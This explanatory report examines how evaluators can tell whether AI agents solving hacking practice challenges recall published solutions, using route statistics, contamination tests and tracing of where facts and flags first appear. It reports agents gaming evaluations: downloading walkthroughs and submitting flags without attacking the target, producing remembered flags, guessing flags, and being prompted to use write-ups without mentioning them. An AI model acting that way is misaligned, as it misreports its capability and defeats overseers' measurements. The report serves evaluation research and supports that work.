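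A detail also has to be unusual among write-ups in general. Many authors use the same stock file names and example passwords, and some copy mistakes from a shared tutorial, so an agent could learn these without seeing a solution to this target. Searching write-ups of other targets would show whether a detail is specific to this one.

A model can produce a long word-for-word match without having trained on the original text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. They deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models on what remained. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers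 also deleted every stretch of text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, models trained on the remaining data completed about 1%.

Liu and colleagues traced the survivors to two causes. Some passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and some followed a predictable pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. The patterns correspond to forced steps in a route, and the near-duplicates to challenges adapted from older ones. An agent could match a write-up for Millrace because it remembers one for the machine on which Millrace was based. To identify the patterns, the researchers checked whether models trained on different data produced the same completions. The same check would help with routes. If a model whose training ended before the Millrace write-ups appeared also takes route A, an agent could take that route without remembering them.

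### Agents that know the genre

Training on many write-ups teaches an agent what challenge makers tend to do. Such an agent might try the backup on Millrace because, in its training data, a backup left on a practice machine was usually there for the attacker to find. It would match Millrace's write-ups at every sensible step without having seen this target. This is the most damaging objection to inferring contamination from an exact match, because the agents most likely to have seen the target's write-up are also likely to have seen thousands of others.

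There is good evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* tests them with CTFKnow, a set of 3,992 questions, half multiple-choice and half open-ended. A typical question describes a situation in a challenge and asks which method would work. GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while five undergraduate competitors averaged 63% on a sample.

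The open-ended questions are closer to what an agent faces, because they offer no list of answers. A second model marked an answer correct only if it would, without any changes, have the same effect as the write-up's method. GPT-4o answered 50.7% of the questions correctly, with close to 80% on questions from the easiest challenges and about 45% on those from the hardest.

If an agent with general knowledge picks the documented option about half the time, each choice on route A has a ratio of 1.8. The four choices together give a ratio of about 10, which raises the 2% prior to 18%. This is a rough use of the CTFKnow result, because a different method with the same effect would also have been marked correct. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. CTFKnow also can't cleanly separate general knowledge from recall, because its questions come from public write-ups and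 a model may have answered some of them by remembering the challenge.

Training experiments avoid part of this problem. Zhuo and colleagues collected 486 runs in which agents had captured the flag on 274 practice challenges, and used them to train open models further. They first removed any challenges that appeared in the three benchmarks they would test on. Their largest model's average score across the three rose 9.9 points, from 22.0% to 31.9%, although the paper's abstract puts the maximum gain at 11.6 points. Its score rose from 65.9% to 83.5% on InterCode-CTF and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. The training runs did not contain solutions to the test challenges, so the models must have learned something more general than those solutions.

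The training may have taught the models to use their tools properly, or to act on solutions they remembered from earlier training, rather than teaching them how challenges work. Zhuo and colleagues measured flags captured, but did not check whether the trained models followed published routes more closely.

Their method suggests how closer matching could arise. When collecting the runs, they put write-ups in some agents' prompts and told those agents to use them without mentioning them. They then removed the write-ups from the recorded runs before training. In those records, the agent goes to the right place for no visible reason. A model trained on them could learn to act as if it had read a write-up, even on a target for which it has never seen one.

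General learning of this kind makes an agent with no memory of the target more likely to take the sensible steps, but much less likely to reproduce arbitrary details. An agent may learn from thousands of other write-ups to open the backup first, but it won't learn from them to call a file teacup.txt or to wait ten minutes for a task that runs every minute. Zhuo and colleagues also varied port numbers and file paths between attempts, partly to keep agents from depending on such details. So details specific to one target can still distinguish recall of that target from general knowledge, even when the route no longer can. Many runs will contain no such detail, and the analyst will have to leave those undecided.

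### How OpenAI found exposure in a coding benchmark

Researchers have used details of this kind to show that models had seen the solutions to coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. The original human-written fix, called the gold patch, is public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

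The first signs of contamination came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, partly because some hidden tests check for details that the task description leaves out. One task, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly require. The model mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and guessed that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django added it in 4.1. The model could hardly have worked this out from the bug report, but it could have learned it from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark.

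OpenAI then searched for exposure systematically. It gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, gold patch and tests for each task, and had it prompt three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to vary its approach. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had come out and graded the contamination from none to strong. Because GPT-5 had the answers, its prompts could have given them away, so a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

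All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions, but the published examples vary in strength as evidence. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned the corrected code with the right file path and line numbers, which nobody could deduce from an identifier. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word and the four lines of code beneath it. However, the gold patch deletes those lines, so a model that had read only the old public code could have quoted them. GPT-5.2 received a hint containing half of the new condition and supplied the other half. OpenAI calls the model's answer the exact gold patch, but the model put the new lines at the start of the function, and the gold patch puts them further down.

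OpenAI ran the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found rarer and milder cases, with no complete gold patch reproduced word for word. This makes it less likely that persistent questioning produces strong matches regardless of the benchmark. However, Pro's public tasks may also be in training data, so the control is imperfect. OpenAI does not say what share of the Verified tasks each model could reproduce. The news site The Decoder also points to a possible strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better.

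Much of this procedure would work for intrusion routes. An analyst could give a model the name of a practice machine, but no access to it, and ask how people solved it. If the answer contains details that appear only in a write-up, the model has almost certainly seen that write-up or a copy of it. Asking about an unpublished machine would show how much the model makes up when it has no write-up to recall. Failure to produce such details would be only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the write-up, because it may refuse to describe an attack or may recall the solution only when it has access to the machine's files.

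Success would raise the prior. If it moved the analyst from 2% to 50%, a match on four choices that habit favours would then give 62% instead of 3%. But success would not show that the agent used what it remembered. An agent can recite the Millrace write-up when asked and still find the backup file by searching the website. On SWE-bench Verified, the hidden tests sometimes provide evidence that a model used its memory. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and in 35.5% of them the tests require particular features of the original repair. In one, the solution must contain a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a model that passes has either guessed the name or remembered it. Practice machines seldom require such unstated details, because their makers want people who haven't seen the solution to be able to solve them.

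## How routes vary across repeated runs

Language models choose their words with some randomness, so an agent given the same prompt on the same machine can take different routes in different runs. If it takes route A through Millrace in a single run, it might do so every time or only occasionally. The exact 95% confidence interval for route A's true share of runs is then 2.5% to 100%.

Agents' actions vary a good deal between identical runs. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require finding and combining facts from several documents. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. Ranking the models by accuracy from a single run per question would have given the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

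Repeated runs show how often the agent takes each route, but only if the runs are independent. Mehta warns that they are not independent when tools keep changes from earlier runs. On Millrace, a program left on the server during one run could give the agent a way in on the next, so the evaluator has to restore the machine and clear the agent's notes between runs.

### Measuring the spread

Suppose the agent captures the Millrace flag in 20 runs, taking route A in 18 of them and routes B and C once each. The evaluator then runs the agent on a control target, an unpublished machine with the same three kinds of opening. In 20 successful runs there, it takes the equivalent of route A in 11, route B in six and route C in three.

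Write $p_j$ for the share of Millrace runs that take route $j$, and $q_j$ for the share on the control. The simplest measure is the share on the documented route, $p_A$, which is 0.90 on Millrace. Entropy measures how widely the runs spread over all the routes:

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j.$$

It is 0 bits if every run takes the same route and $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits if the runs divide equally among three. Total variation distance compares the two machines:

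$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j |p_j-q_j|.$$

| | Millrace | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on routes A, B and C | 18, 1, 1 | 11, 6, 3 |
| Share on route A | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Entropy | 0.57 bits | 1.41 bits |

The total variation distance is $\frac12(0.35+0.25+0.10)=0.35$, so seven of the 20 Millrace runs would have to switch routes for the two distributions to match.

Entropy does not depend on which route is popular. An agent that took the undocumented route C 18 times would also score 0.57 bits, although its runs would give no reason to suspect contamination from the write-ups. Total variation distance is rarely zero, because small samples differ by chance. Two sets of 20 runs from the same distribution, with route shares like those of the two machines combined, would differ by about 0.14 on average. The share of runs on the documented route is the measure most relevant to contamination,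 but it is also uncertain. A result of 18 out of 20 gives a 95% interval from 68% to 99%.

### A contamination test for sampled text

The idea of detecting contamination from how much a model's outputs vary comes from work on text. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD) in *Generalization or Memorization*. They reasoned that a model can usually express an answer in many ways, so if it keeps producing nearly the same text, it has probably memorized that text.

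CDD gives the model the same prompt many times. One output, $s_0$, uses a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most probable next token. Another 50 outputs, $s_1,\dots,s_{50}$, use a temperature of 0.8, which allows some randomness. The test counts the token edits that separate each of the 50 from $s_0$, then computes the share that lie close to it:

$$\text{Peak}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\text{ED}(s_i,s_0)\le \alpha\, l\big].$$

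Here $n$ is the number of random outputs, ED is the edit distance, $l$ is the length of the longest output, capped at 100 tokens, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 for each output that meets the condition and 0 otherwise. CDD labels the prompt contaminated if Peak exceeds a cut-off $\xi$. By default, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\xi=0.01$. When $l$ is 100, an output therefore counts as close if it differs from $s_0$ by at most five edits. One close output among 50 gives a Peak of 0.02, which is enough for CDD to label the prompt contaminated.

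Dong and colleagues compare the model's outputs with its own zero-temperature answer because it may have trained on a variant of the published answer, such as a paraphrase or a different correct solution. The test can therefore work even if no one knows which version was in the training data.

To measure how well CDD works, the researchers built DETCON, a set of 2,224 detection tasks. They took four models of about seven billion parameters and trained two on test questions from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and two on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate, the amount of other training data mixed in, and the number of times each model was trained on the test data, from 0 to 20. They used the original answers for some models and reworded versions for others. Each task tests whether a detector can identify if a particular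 model was trained on a particular question.

CDD was right in 71.5% of the programming tasks and 70.6% of the mathematics tasks, compared with 56.3% and 65.6% for the best competing methods. It also kept working on reworded answers, where the other methods struggled. Still, nearly three in ten of its labels were wrong.

Dong and colleagues also tested two versions of ChatGPT, using stricter settings of $\alpha=0$ and $\xi=0.2$, so CDD labelled a problem contaminated only if more than a fifth of the outputs were identical to $s_0$. It labelled 24% of HumanEval problems contaminated for the earlier version and 41% for the later one. The figures fell to 10% and 11% when the researchers translated the problems and changed their form, and to zero on 90 programming problems published after the models' training data ended. The result on the new problems is weaker evidence because ChatGPT solved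 only 6% to 8% of them, and a model may produce varied answers simply because it doesn't know how to solve a problem. The rewritten problems were meant to address this objection, but ChatGPT's success rate fell on those too.

### Contamination that leaves outputs varied

CDD can detect training on test data only if that training makes the outputs more alike. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) examined when this happens in small models of 70 million to 410 million parameters, across 144 combinations of model size, training method, training length, dataset and number of repetitions of the test data.

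The largest model's training data contained ten copies of each contaminated mathematics problem. When training adjusted a number of parameters equal to 0.19% of the model's total, CDD was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 92% when that figure was 5.9%, and 96% when training adjusted the whole model. With one copy of each problem, which Sela considers the most realistic case, CDD was at or near chance under every training method on all three datasets.

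One problem asks how many crayons Martha has after losing half of her 18 and buying 20 more. After the lightest training, the model had learned the layout of the published solutions, but it answered 42 at temperature zero and 38 in a random sample, when the correct answer is 29. After full training, it reproduced the published solution both times. Both models had trained on the problem, but CDD could detect this only in the fully trained one.

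Two methods that use the model's internal probabilities did better than CDD. One of them, perplexity, measures how unlikely a text is according to the model. On the largest model, it exceeded 55% accuracy in 26 of 27 comparisons, while CDD did so in seven, even though Sela had chosen CDD's cut-off to suit the evaluation data. Changing CDD's other settings did not help where it had failed.

Sela cautions against extending these results to larger models, which memorize more readily, or to contamination in a model's original training data. Even so, the results are a reason not to conclude that an agent is uncontaminated just because its routes vary. An agent might remember the Millrace write-ups well enough to recognise the backup file in some runs and take another route in the rest.

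### What changes with short routes

To apply CDD to intrusions, the evaluator replaces tokens with coded steps, runs the agent once at temperature zero and 20 times at its normal setting, and computes Peak in the same way. The default settings then flag contamination far too easily. Route A has eight steps, so the permitted distance is $0.05\times 8=0.4$ of an edit, which admits only identical routes. If one of the 20 runs is identical to the temperature-zero run, Peak is 0.05, well above the cut-off of 0.01.

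If route A is the agent's zero-temperature route on both machines, Peak is 0.90 on Millrace and 0.55 on the control. CDD would label both contaminated, although the control has no published solution. The settings used for ChatGPT are closer to an exact comparison of routes, but they would also label both contaminated. Even an agent that picked among the three routes at random would exceed the 0.2 cut-off about 85% of the time.

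An exact repeat is weaker evidence of contamination for routes than for text because routes are much shorter sequences. Dong and colleagues illustrate their idea with a model that gives each token in its output an average probability of 0.95. The chance of producing a particular run of 100 tokens is then about $0.95^{100}\approx 0.006$, so repetition is surprising. At the same probability per step, an agent that remembers nothing would repeat an eight-step route about two-thirds of the time ($0.95^8\approx 0.66$). Forced steps make repetition more likely still, and on Millrace an exact repeat shows only that the agent chose the same opening.

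A larger $\alpha$ does not help. Allowing a single edit would require an $\alpha$ of at least 0.125, and at 0.375 route B would count as close to route A.

In tests on ordinary office tasks, agents repeated procedures much more than wording. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 purpose-built tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each model ten times on each task. The tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, while the final written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Because the tasks were purpose-built, memorized solutions probably don't explain the repeated procedures. A tool sequence is not an intrusion route, but both leave out the wording that CDD relies on when applied to text.

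CDD's comparison with the model's own output is also less useful here, because an evaluator who has collected the write-ups can compare the runs with the documented routes and see whether the agent is repeating a published solution or a plan of its own. Either comparison measures how an agent behaves on a machine over many runs, but it can't identify which runs relied on memory, a limitation that Milner and colleagues note in existing contamination detectors.

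### Habit

When an agent keeps taking the same route, the main alternative explanation to contamination is habit. The best evidence about these habits comes from *CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 630 sessions of five agents attacking three web applications. It sorted the agents' web requests into ten families of attack, such as SQL injection and login bypass. In 180 of the sessions, the agents chose their own attacks under four versions of the prompt, with three repeats for each combination of agent, application and prompt. In the other 450, the agent was prompted to concentrate on one family.

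The table gives averages for the sessions in which the agents chose freely. Entropy would reach its maximum of 3.32 bits if an agent used all ten families equally.

| Agent | Entropy | Families tried per session | Share of the session's most-used family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.61 bits | 7.8 | 32% |
| Kimi | 2.38 bits | 7.2 | 35% |
| GLM | 2.20 bits | 7.7 | 45% |
| Codex | 1.65 bits | 4.1 | 51% |
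| Gemini | 1.12 bits | 3.1 | 67% |

Lim and colleagues' conclusion that every agent keeps to a narrow set of attacks fits Gemini and Codex well, but Claude's figures support it only weakly, since Claude tried most of the attack families in a typical session. The differences between agents are better established. In 5,000 random reshufflings of the agents' labels, the average difference between agents never reached the observed value. A simple classifier also identified the agent from its mix of attacks in 65% of sessions, compared with 20% for guessing.

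To compare the effects of prompts, agents and targets, the researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation distance, is zero for identical distributions. It measures how far two distributions lie from their average, $m=\frac12(p+q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{m_j}.$$

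Changing the prompt shifted an agent's distribution by 0.038 on average, while the agents differed from each other by 0.054. An evaluator therefore can't remove an agent's habits by rewording the prompt.

The agents did not choose attacks according to how often they worked. Codex spent 31.5% of its attacks looking for exposed information, and 22.1% of those succeeded. It tried to bypass logins less often, even though 46.8% of those attempts succeeded. An agent can therefore keep choosing an option for no reason that an analyst can see in the target. On Millrace, such a preference would look just like a remembered write-up.

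Telling an agent to try something else does not show whether habit or memory explains its route either. In the 450 directed sessions, between 24% (Gemini) and 64% (Codex) of agents' attacks were from the requested family, and agents complied more readily when they already favoured that family. An agent that kept to route A after being told to try the upload form could be doing so from habit or from memory.

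Lim and colleagues count attempted attacks by broad family, so their figures don't show how often an agent would repeat a complete route. They also don't establish where the agents' habits come from, though general knowledge from other write-ups is one possible source.

### Other reasons for repeating a route

A low temperature concentrates an agent's choices. If a model picks option $j$ with probability $p_j$ at temperature 1, and the choice depends on a single token, its probability at temperature $T$ is

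$$p_j(T)=\frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

An agent that picked the three openings with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 would pick the first 91% of the time at a temperature of 0.25. Temperature alone could produce the entire difference between Millrace and the control. The evaluator has to use the same temperature for both, although some models don't let users set it. Yagubyan notes that OpenAI's o1 has no temperature parameter.

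The scaffold, meaning the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, can have a similar effect. If its instructions begin with a search for forgotten files, the agent will find backups first on any machine. *CyBiasBench* can't separate this influence from the model's own, because each model ran in a different command-line program. Developers may also train agents to act consistently across runs. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) measures how much an agent's runs differ and uses the result as a training reward, which significantly reduced the variation.

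Competent agents also tend to take similar routes across runs. Mehta found that models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when their ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% when the runs followed four or more. Much of this gap reflects the difficulty of the questions, and agents can also be consistently wrong. Evaluators should still expect strong agents to take similar routes on easy machines, whether or not anyone has published a solution.

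Some entrances are easier to find than others, as Millrace's backup file may be, and most agents will try those first. Lim and colleagues saw a similar pattern on OWASP Juice Shop, a public practice application, where all five agents used much the same mix of attacks. The average difference between agents was 0.038 there, compared with 0.144 on Vuln-Shop, which the researchers built themselves. They attribute the agreement to Juice Shop's textbook flaws. However, Juice Shop also has published solutions, so shared memory of them could have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

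Counting only successful runs can also make an agent seem to favor one route. If an agent starts on routes A and B equally often, but succeeds in 90% of the runs that start on A and 10% of those that start on B, then 90% of its successful runs will follow route A, although it never preferred that route. The evaluator can check for this by recording the first opening the agent pursued in every run, including the failures.

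### Comparing the agent with itself

A control target addresses many of these explanations at once. The agent has the same habits, scaffold, temperature and general skill on both machines, so those factors should affect its choices in much the same way on each, but only Millrace has write-ups that the agent could remember.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both machines had the same true share of route A. It keeps the total of 29 runs on route A fixed and counts the ways they could be split between two groups of 20. For 18 against 11, the two-sided probability is 0.03. This result is fragile, because 12 control runs on route A instead of 11 would have raised the probability to 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated difference of 35 percentage points is also imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval from 10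 to 60.

This is moderate evidence that the agent favours route A more on Millrace than on the control. To turn it into an estimate of contamination, the evaluator needs further assumptions. Suppose a remembered write-up always leads to route A, and the agent otherwise behaves as it does on the control. If $f$ is the share of runs that rely on recall, then

$$0.90=f+(1-f)\times 0.55,$$

which gives $f\approx 0.78$. If the true share on the control were 75%, which is within its margin of error, $f$ would be 0.60. And if Millrace's backup file were simply easier to find than the control's, $f$ could be zero.

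Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. The table gives the approximate number of successful runs needed on each machine for an 80% chance of a significant result, if the true share on Millrace is 90%.

| True share on the control | Difference | Runs on each machine |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 points | 30 |
| 70% | 20 points | 70 |
| 80% | 10 points | 220 |

A session in *CyBiasBench* took about ten minutes. At that speed, 220 successful runs on each of two machines would take about 73 hours, and longer if some runs fail. An evaluator might try to get more from fewer runs by also comparing the agent's first action in the backup, with the password, and after logging in. But each extra comparison makes a chance result more likely. With four comparisons in total, the usual correction lowers the threshold for each to 0.0125, so the 0.03 for route A no longer passes.

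More runs also can't correct for a poorly matched control. When Lim and colleagues moved an agent from one application to another, its mix of attacks changed by 0.217 on average, about four times the average difference between agents. Milner and colleagues classified traces by whether the agent advanced steadily, backtracked or made no net progress, and found that these patterns were about three times as strongly associated with the type of challenge as with the model. Two machines can therefore produce different route distributions even if the agent remembers neither, and Fisher's test does not adjust for differences between the machines.

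Several controls show better than one how much the share of runs that take one kind of route normally varies between machines. Suppose the evaluator runs the agent repeatedly on 19 unpublished machines, each with an opening equivalent to Millrace's backup file. If Millrace is no different from the others, the chance that it has the highest share of runs through that opening is one in 20, ignoring ties. For this purpose, 20 runs on each of 19 controls are far more informative than 380 runs on one.

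## Where the agent got the facts it used

Comparing Millrace with control machines takes many runs and can't show which runs relied on memory, but tracing where the agent got its facts sometimes can. An agent that takes route A needs details it would normally learn only from the machine, such as the path of the backup file and the employee's password. An analyst can find where each detail first appears in the trace. If the agent used the password before any response contained it, the agent must have remembered it, looked it up, guessed it or worked it out.

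### Dating each fact

Let $u(x)$ be the first step at which the agent writes the fact $x$, in an action or in its reasoning, and let $r(x)$ be the first step at which a response contains it. The opening prompt counts as step 0. The fact is supported if

$$r(x)<u(x).$$

A response counts as support for a fact only if it came in an earlier step than the agent's first use of that fact, because within a step the agent acts before it sees the response. In this invented run on Millrace, one fact fails this test.

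| Fact | A response first contains it | The agent first writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Port of the remote-login service | Step 1 | Step 9 |
| Path of the backup file | Step 4 | Step 5 |
| Employee's username | Step 6 | Step 9 |
| Employee's password | Never | Step 9 |
| Path of the scheduled script | Step 12 | Step 13 |
| Flag | Step 15 | Step 16 |

The agent downloaded the backup at step 5, listed the files in it at step 6 and logged in as the employee at step 9. It never opened the settings file that contains the password.

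The agent skipped the step coded P, and that omission is the best evidence of recall in the trace. But a comparison of routes would make this run look less suspicious than an ordinary run on route A, because the agent's route, SWGLTXF, fails the exact match and has an edit distance of 0.125 from the write-ups.

Fact tracing can also help on machines with a single working route, where an exact match has a likelihood ratio of 1. Every successful agent has to use the password, but an agent with no memory of it has to find it first.

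When an agent uses a password it hasn't read during the run, the strength of the evidence for contamination depends on how easily the agent could have guessed it. Suppose one in 1,000 uncontaminated runs would guess the password, and one in ten runs that rely on a remembered write-up would use it before reading it. The ratio is $0.1/0.001=100$, which raises a 2% prior probability of contamination to 67%. If the agent reads the password before using it, the probability falls only to 1.8%, because most agents that follow a remembered walkthrough will also open the settings file at the same step.

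### Innocent sources

The most common complication in tracing passwords and paths is that the agent may have guessed them. The default password on Millrace's management page is probably in public lists, and many sites use the same few names for their backups. Guessing usually produces failed attempts, so an agent that tried 30 common filenames before finding the backup was probably searching. If it requested a long, unusual path on its first attempt, it probably got the path some other way.

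An agent can also compute a fact. The target may return a password in encoded form and the agent may decode it in its reasoning, so a search of the earlier responses for the plain text finds nothing. An analyst has to look for encoded and partial versions before calling a fact unsupported. Short values cause the opposite error. The number 22 could be a port, a user's identifier or part of a date, and an accidental match would make a value the agent remembered look as if it came from the target.

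*ATOBench* (2026), which studies how agents verify vulnerabilities when a target gives misleading evidence, reduces such accidents by recording each item's type. It links an agent's actions to the target's responses by comparing these typed values, or cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of longer data). It also records the log line each item came from, so a person can check the link.

An agent's statement that it remembers a task needs the same caution. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), an account of training models for security work, includes instructions for auditing individual traces. The auditor must build a timeline from visible facts and test each suspicion against ordinary explanations. A web address, a keyword or even a remark such as "I remember this task" is not enough to confirm a suspicion without concrete evidence. This seems right, since models can wrongly claim to recognise a challenge.

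The audit's rule on leaked answers applies only when a response or file contains the answer, or something equivalent, from an unauthorised source. A password the agent remembers from training appears in neither, so the rule covers answers the agent looked up but not those it recalled. To find recalled answers, an analyst needs to search for facts the agent used that have no visible source.

### Tracing flags in 1,435 attempts

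Milner and colleagues traced where flags came from with a system called CTF-ABACUS, described in August 2026. They ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a set of Hack The Box challenges, and CTFTiny, a smaller collection of competition tasks. Three models came from US companies (GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2). Each attempt could cost up to $3 in model fees.

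All six models ran in the same agent software, in which a planner hands tasks to helper agents. CTF-ABACUS merges their logs into one sequence and inserts each helper's steps at the point where the planner assigned the task. Without this merging, a password that a helper found could appear to have no source when the planner used it. CTF-ABACUS also keeps the agents' reasoning messages, because a flag may appear there first.

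A program finds where the flag first appeared and when the agent submitted it. A judge model then identifies the first step that genuinely exploited the target, and the order of these events determines the label:

- *Genuine solve*: the flag came from the target after an act of exploitation.
- *Undemonstrated exploit*: the flag came from the target, but the trace shows no such act.
- *Looked up*: the flag came from an outside source.
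- *Agent reasoning*: the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning.
- *Unsolved*: no flag appeared.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol separately labelled every attempt, which produced 2,870 profiles. Security researchers then judged a sample of 92 without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with the system on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges even a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

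Human reviewers also checked all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning. They judged that the agent had derived 115 of them, recalled nine, guessed one and picked up one from the run's context, and they couldn't decide about the last one. Treating every such flag as recalled would therefore have been wrong in at least 117 cases. On the challenge rev-76, all six models produced the flag without executing the intended attack, and the reviewers accepted all six as valid derivations.

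The table shows where the 1,056 recovered flags came from. The Claude judge assigned most of the labels. The first and fourth counts are calculated from the study's percentages and totals.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after an executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derivation that people verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| Direct exposure, without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
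| Outside lookup | 8 | 0.8% |
| Recall from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Run context, guess or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposure accounts for 151 of these and contamination of either kind for only 17. So most of the unsupported flags were badly hidden in their challenges. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench, even though Cybench had the lowest recovery rate of the four benchmarks.

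Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the models' ranking, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60. This count also excludes the verified derivations, so the drop is larger than the effect of exposure and contamination alone.

### Two flags without an attack

Milner and colleagues describe two contaminated runs in detail. In the first, DeepSeek V4 Pro was working on an InterCode-CTF challenge that links to a program. The agent worked out that the program's help option should reveal the flag, but it couldn't download the program because the network failed to find the host. It searched the local files and found only empty ones. It then described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

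In the second run, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted a Cybench web challenge. Again the network failed and the agent couldn't reach the target. It retrieved the write-up from the organisers' public code repository. The write-up explained how to recover the flag from the website's exposed version history and included the flag itself. The agent submitted that flag without carrying out any of the steps on the target.

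Both origins are easy to establish because the target was unreachable and couldn't have supplied the flag. If the network had worked, the first agent might have downloaded the program and read the flag in its help. The flag would then have appeared in the trace as coming from the target, although the agent apparently knew it already.

### Why keywords fail

Reconstructing whole traces takes a lot of work, so Milner and colleagues tested less demanding methods. One detector found the command that first produced the flag and classified it by keywords. It raised an alarm on 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries and 28.2% of those backed by an attack. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore about 1.03, so an alarm is almost no evidence of where a flag came from. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught, was 0.28 on a scale from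 0 to 1.

The same command can serve different purposes. Printing the readable text in a program file is a normal part of analysing it, but on a badly built challenge it also prints the flag. Whether the agent was analysing the program or just retrieving the flag depends on what it knew beforehand and what the command returned.

Summaries of whole runs did little better. Measures based on the mix of tools had an AUC between 0.491 and 0.586. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best single feature reached 0.617. Runs with an executed attack did differ on average from the rest. For example, the agent wrote a script to solve the challenge in 35.7% of them, compared with 12.2% of the other runs. These differences are too weak to classify an individual run.

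### Remembered routes among the genuine solves

CTF-ABACUS has no reference solutions to compare an attack against. Its judges decide whether the agent exploited the target by how far the attack progressed, so they label a run a genuine solve even when the agent carried out a remembered walkthrough.

The labels don't show how many, if any, of the 770 solves backed by an attack followed remembered routes. The agent may have relied on memory in more than the nine cases of recalled flags, because that count includes only cases in which it recalled the flag itself.

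An analyst could use route matching to examine these 770 runs, starting with those on Cybench, where every task comes with a solution script. The analyst could also trace where the agent got passwords, paths and other details, as well as the flag, because an agent that reads the flag from the target may still have used a remembered password earlier in the run.

Fact tracing can miss contamination when an agent remembers which fact to act on. The agent can remember that the backup file matters, search the website in the usual way, and request the file only after a response lists it. Every fact it writes is then supported, so only its choices can provide evidence that it remembered the file's importance.

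### Finding flags online and guessing them

CAISI (2025) built a review tool to look for cheating in its evaluation logs. Three models read each transcript, along with a description of the task and examples of what to look for. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 for each kind of cheating, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average score of at least 5, so it would omit a case that one model scored 10 and the other two scored 2.

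On Cybench, CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a solution from the web, and one in which o3 did. In the example it published, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for text in the flag's format and submitted the result. None of the other models CAISI checked had solved a challenge this way. The logs came from earlier evaluations with different numbers of runs per model, so the counts can't be used to compare rates. People confirmed each case, but the tool may have missed others. Lee and colleagues also saw agents submit flags from public solutions when they had web search.

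Guessing was much more common. All 14 models in that part of CAISI's review tried to guess a flag on at least one of the 40 tasks, usually by combining words from the challenge's description. Some did so in most of their attempts on certain tasks. None of the guesses worked, so a lucky guess is an unlikely explanation for a correct flag with no visible source, although there was one in CTF-ABACUS. This reasoning doesn't apply to passwords, because the makers of practice machines often choose weak ones on purpose.

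Leftover files are another possible source. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution string, or flag, in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within their reach. In a trace, the flag appears in a response before the agent submits it, so it passes the test $r(x)<u(x)$. An analyst therefore has to record which file or computer each response came from as well as when it arrived.

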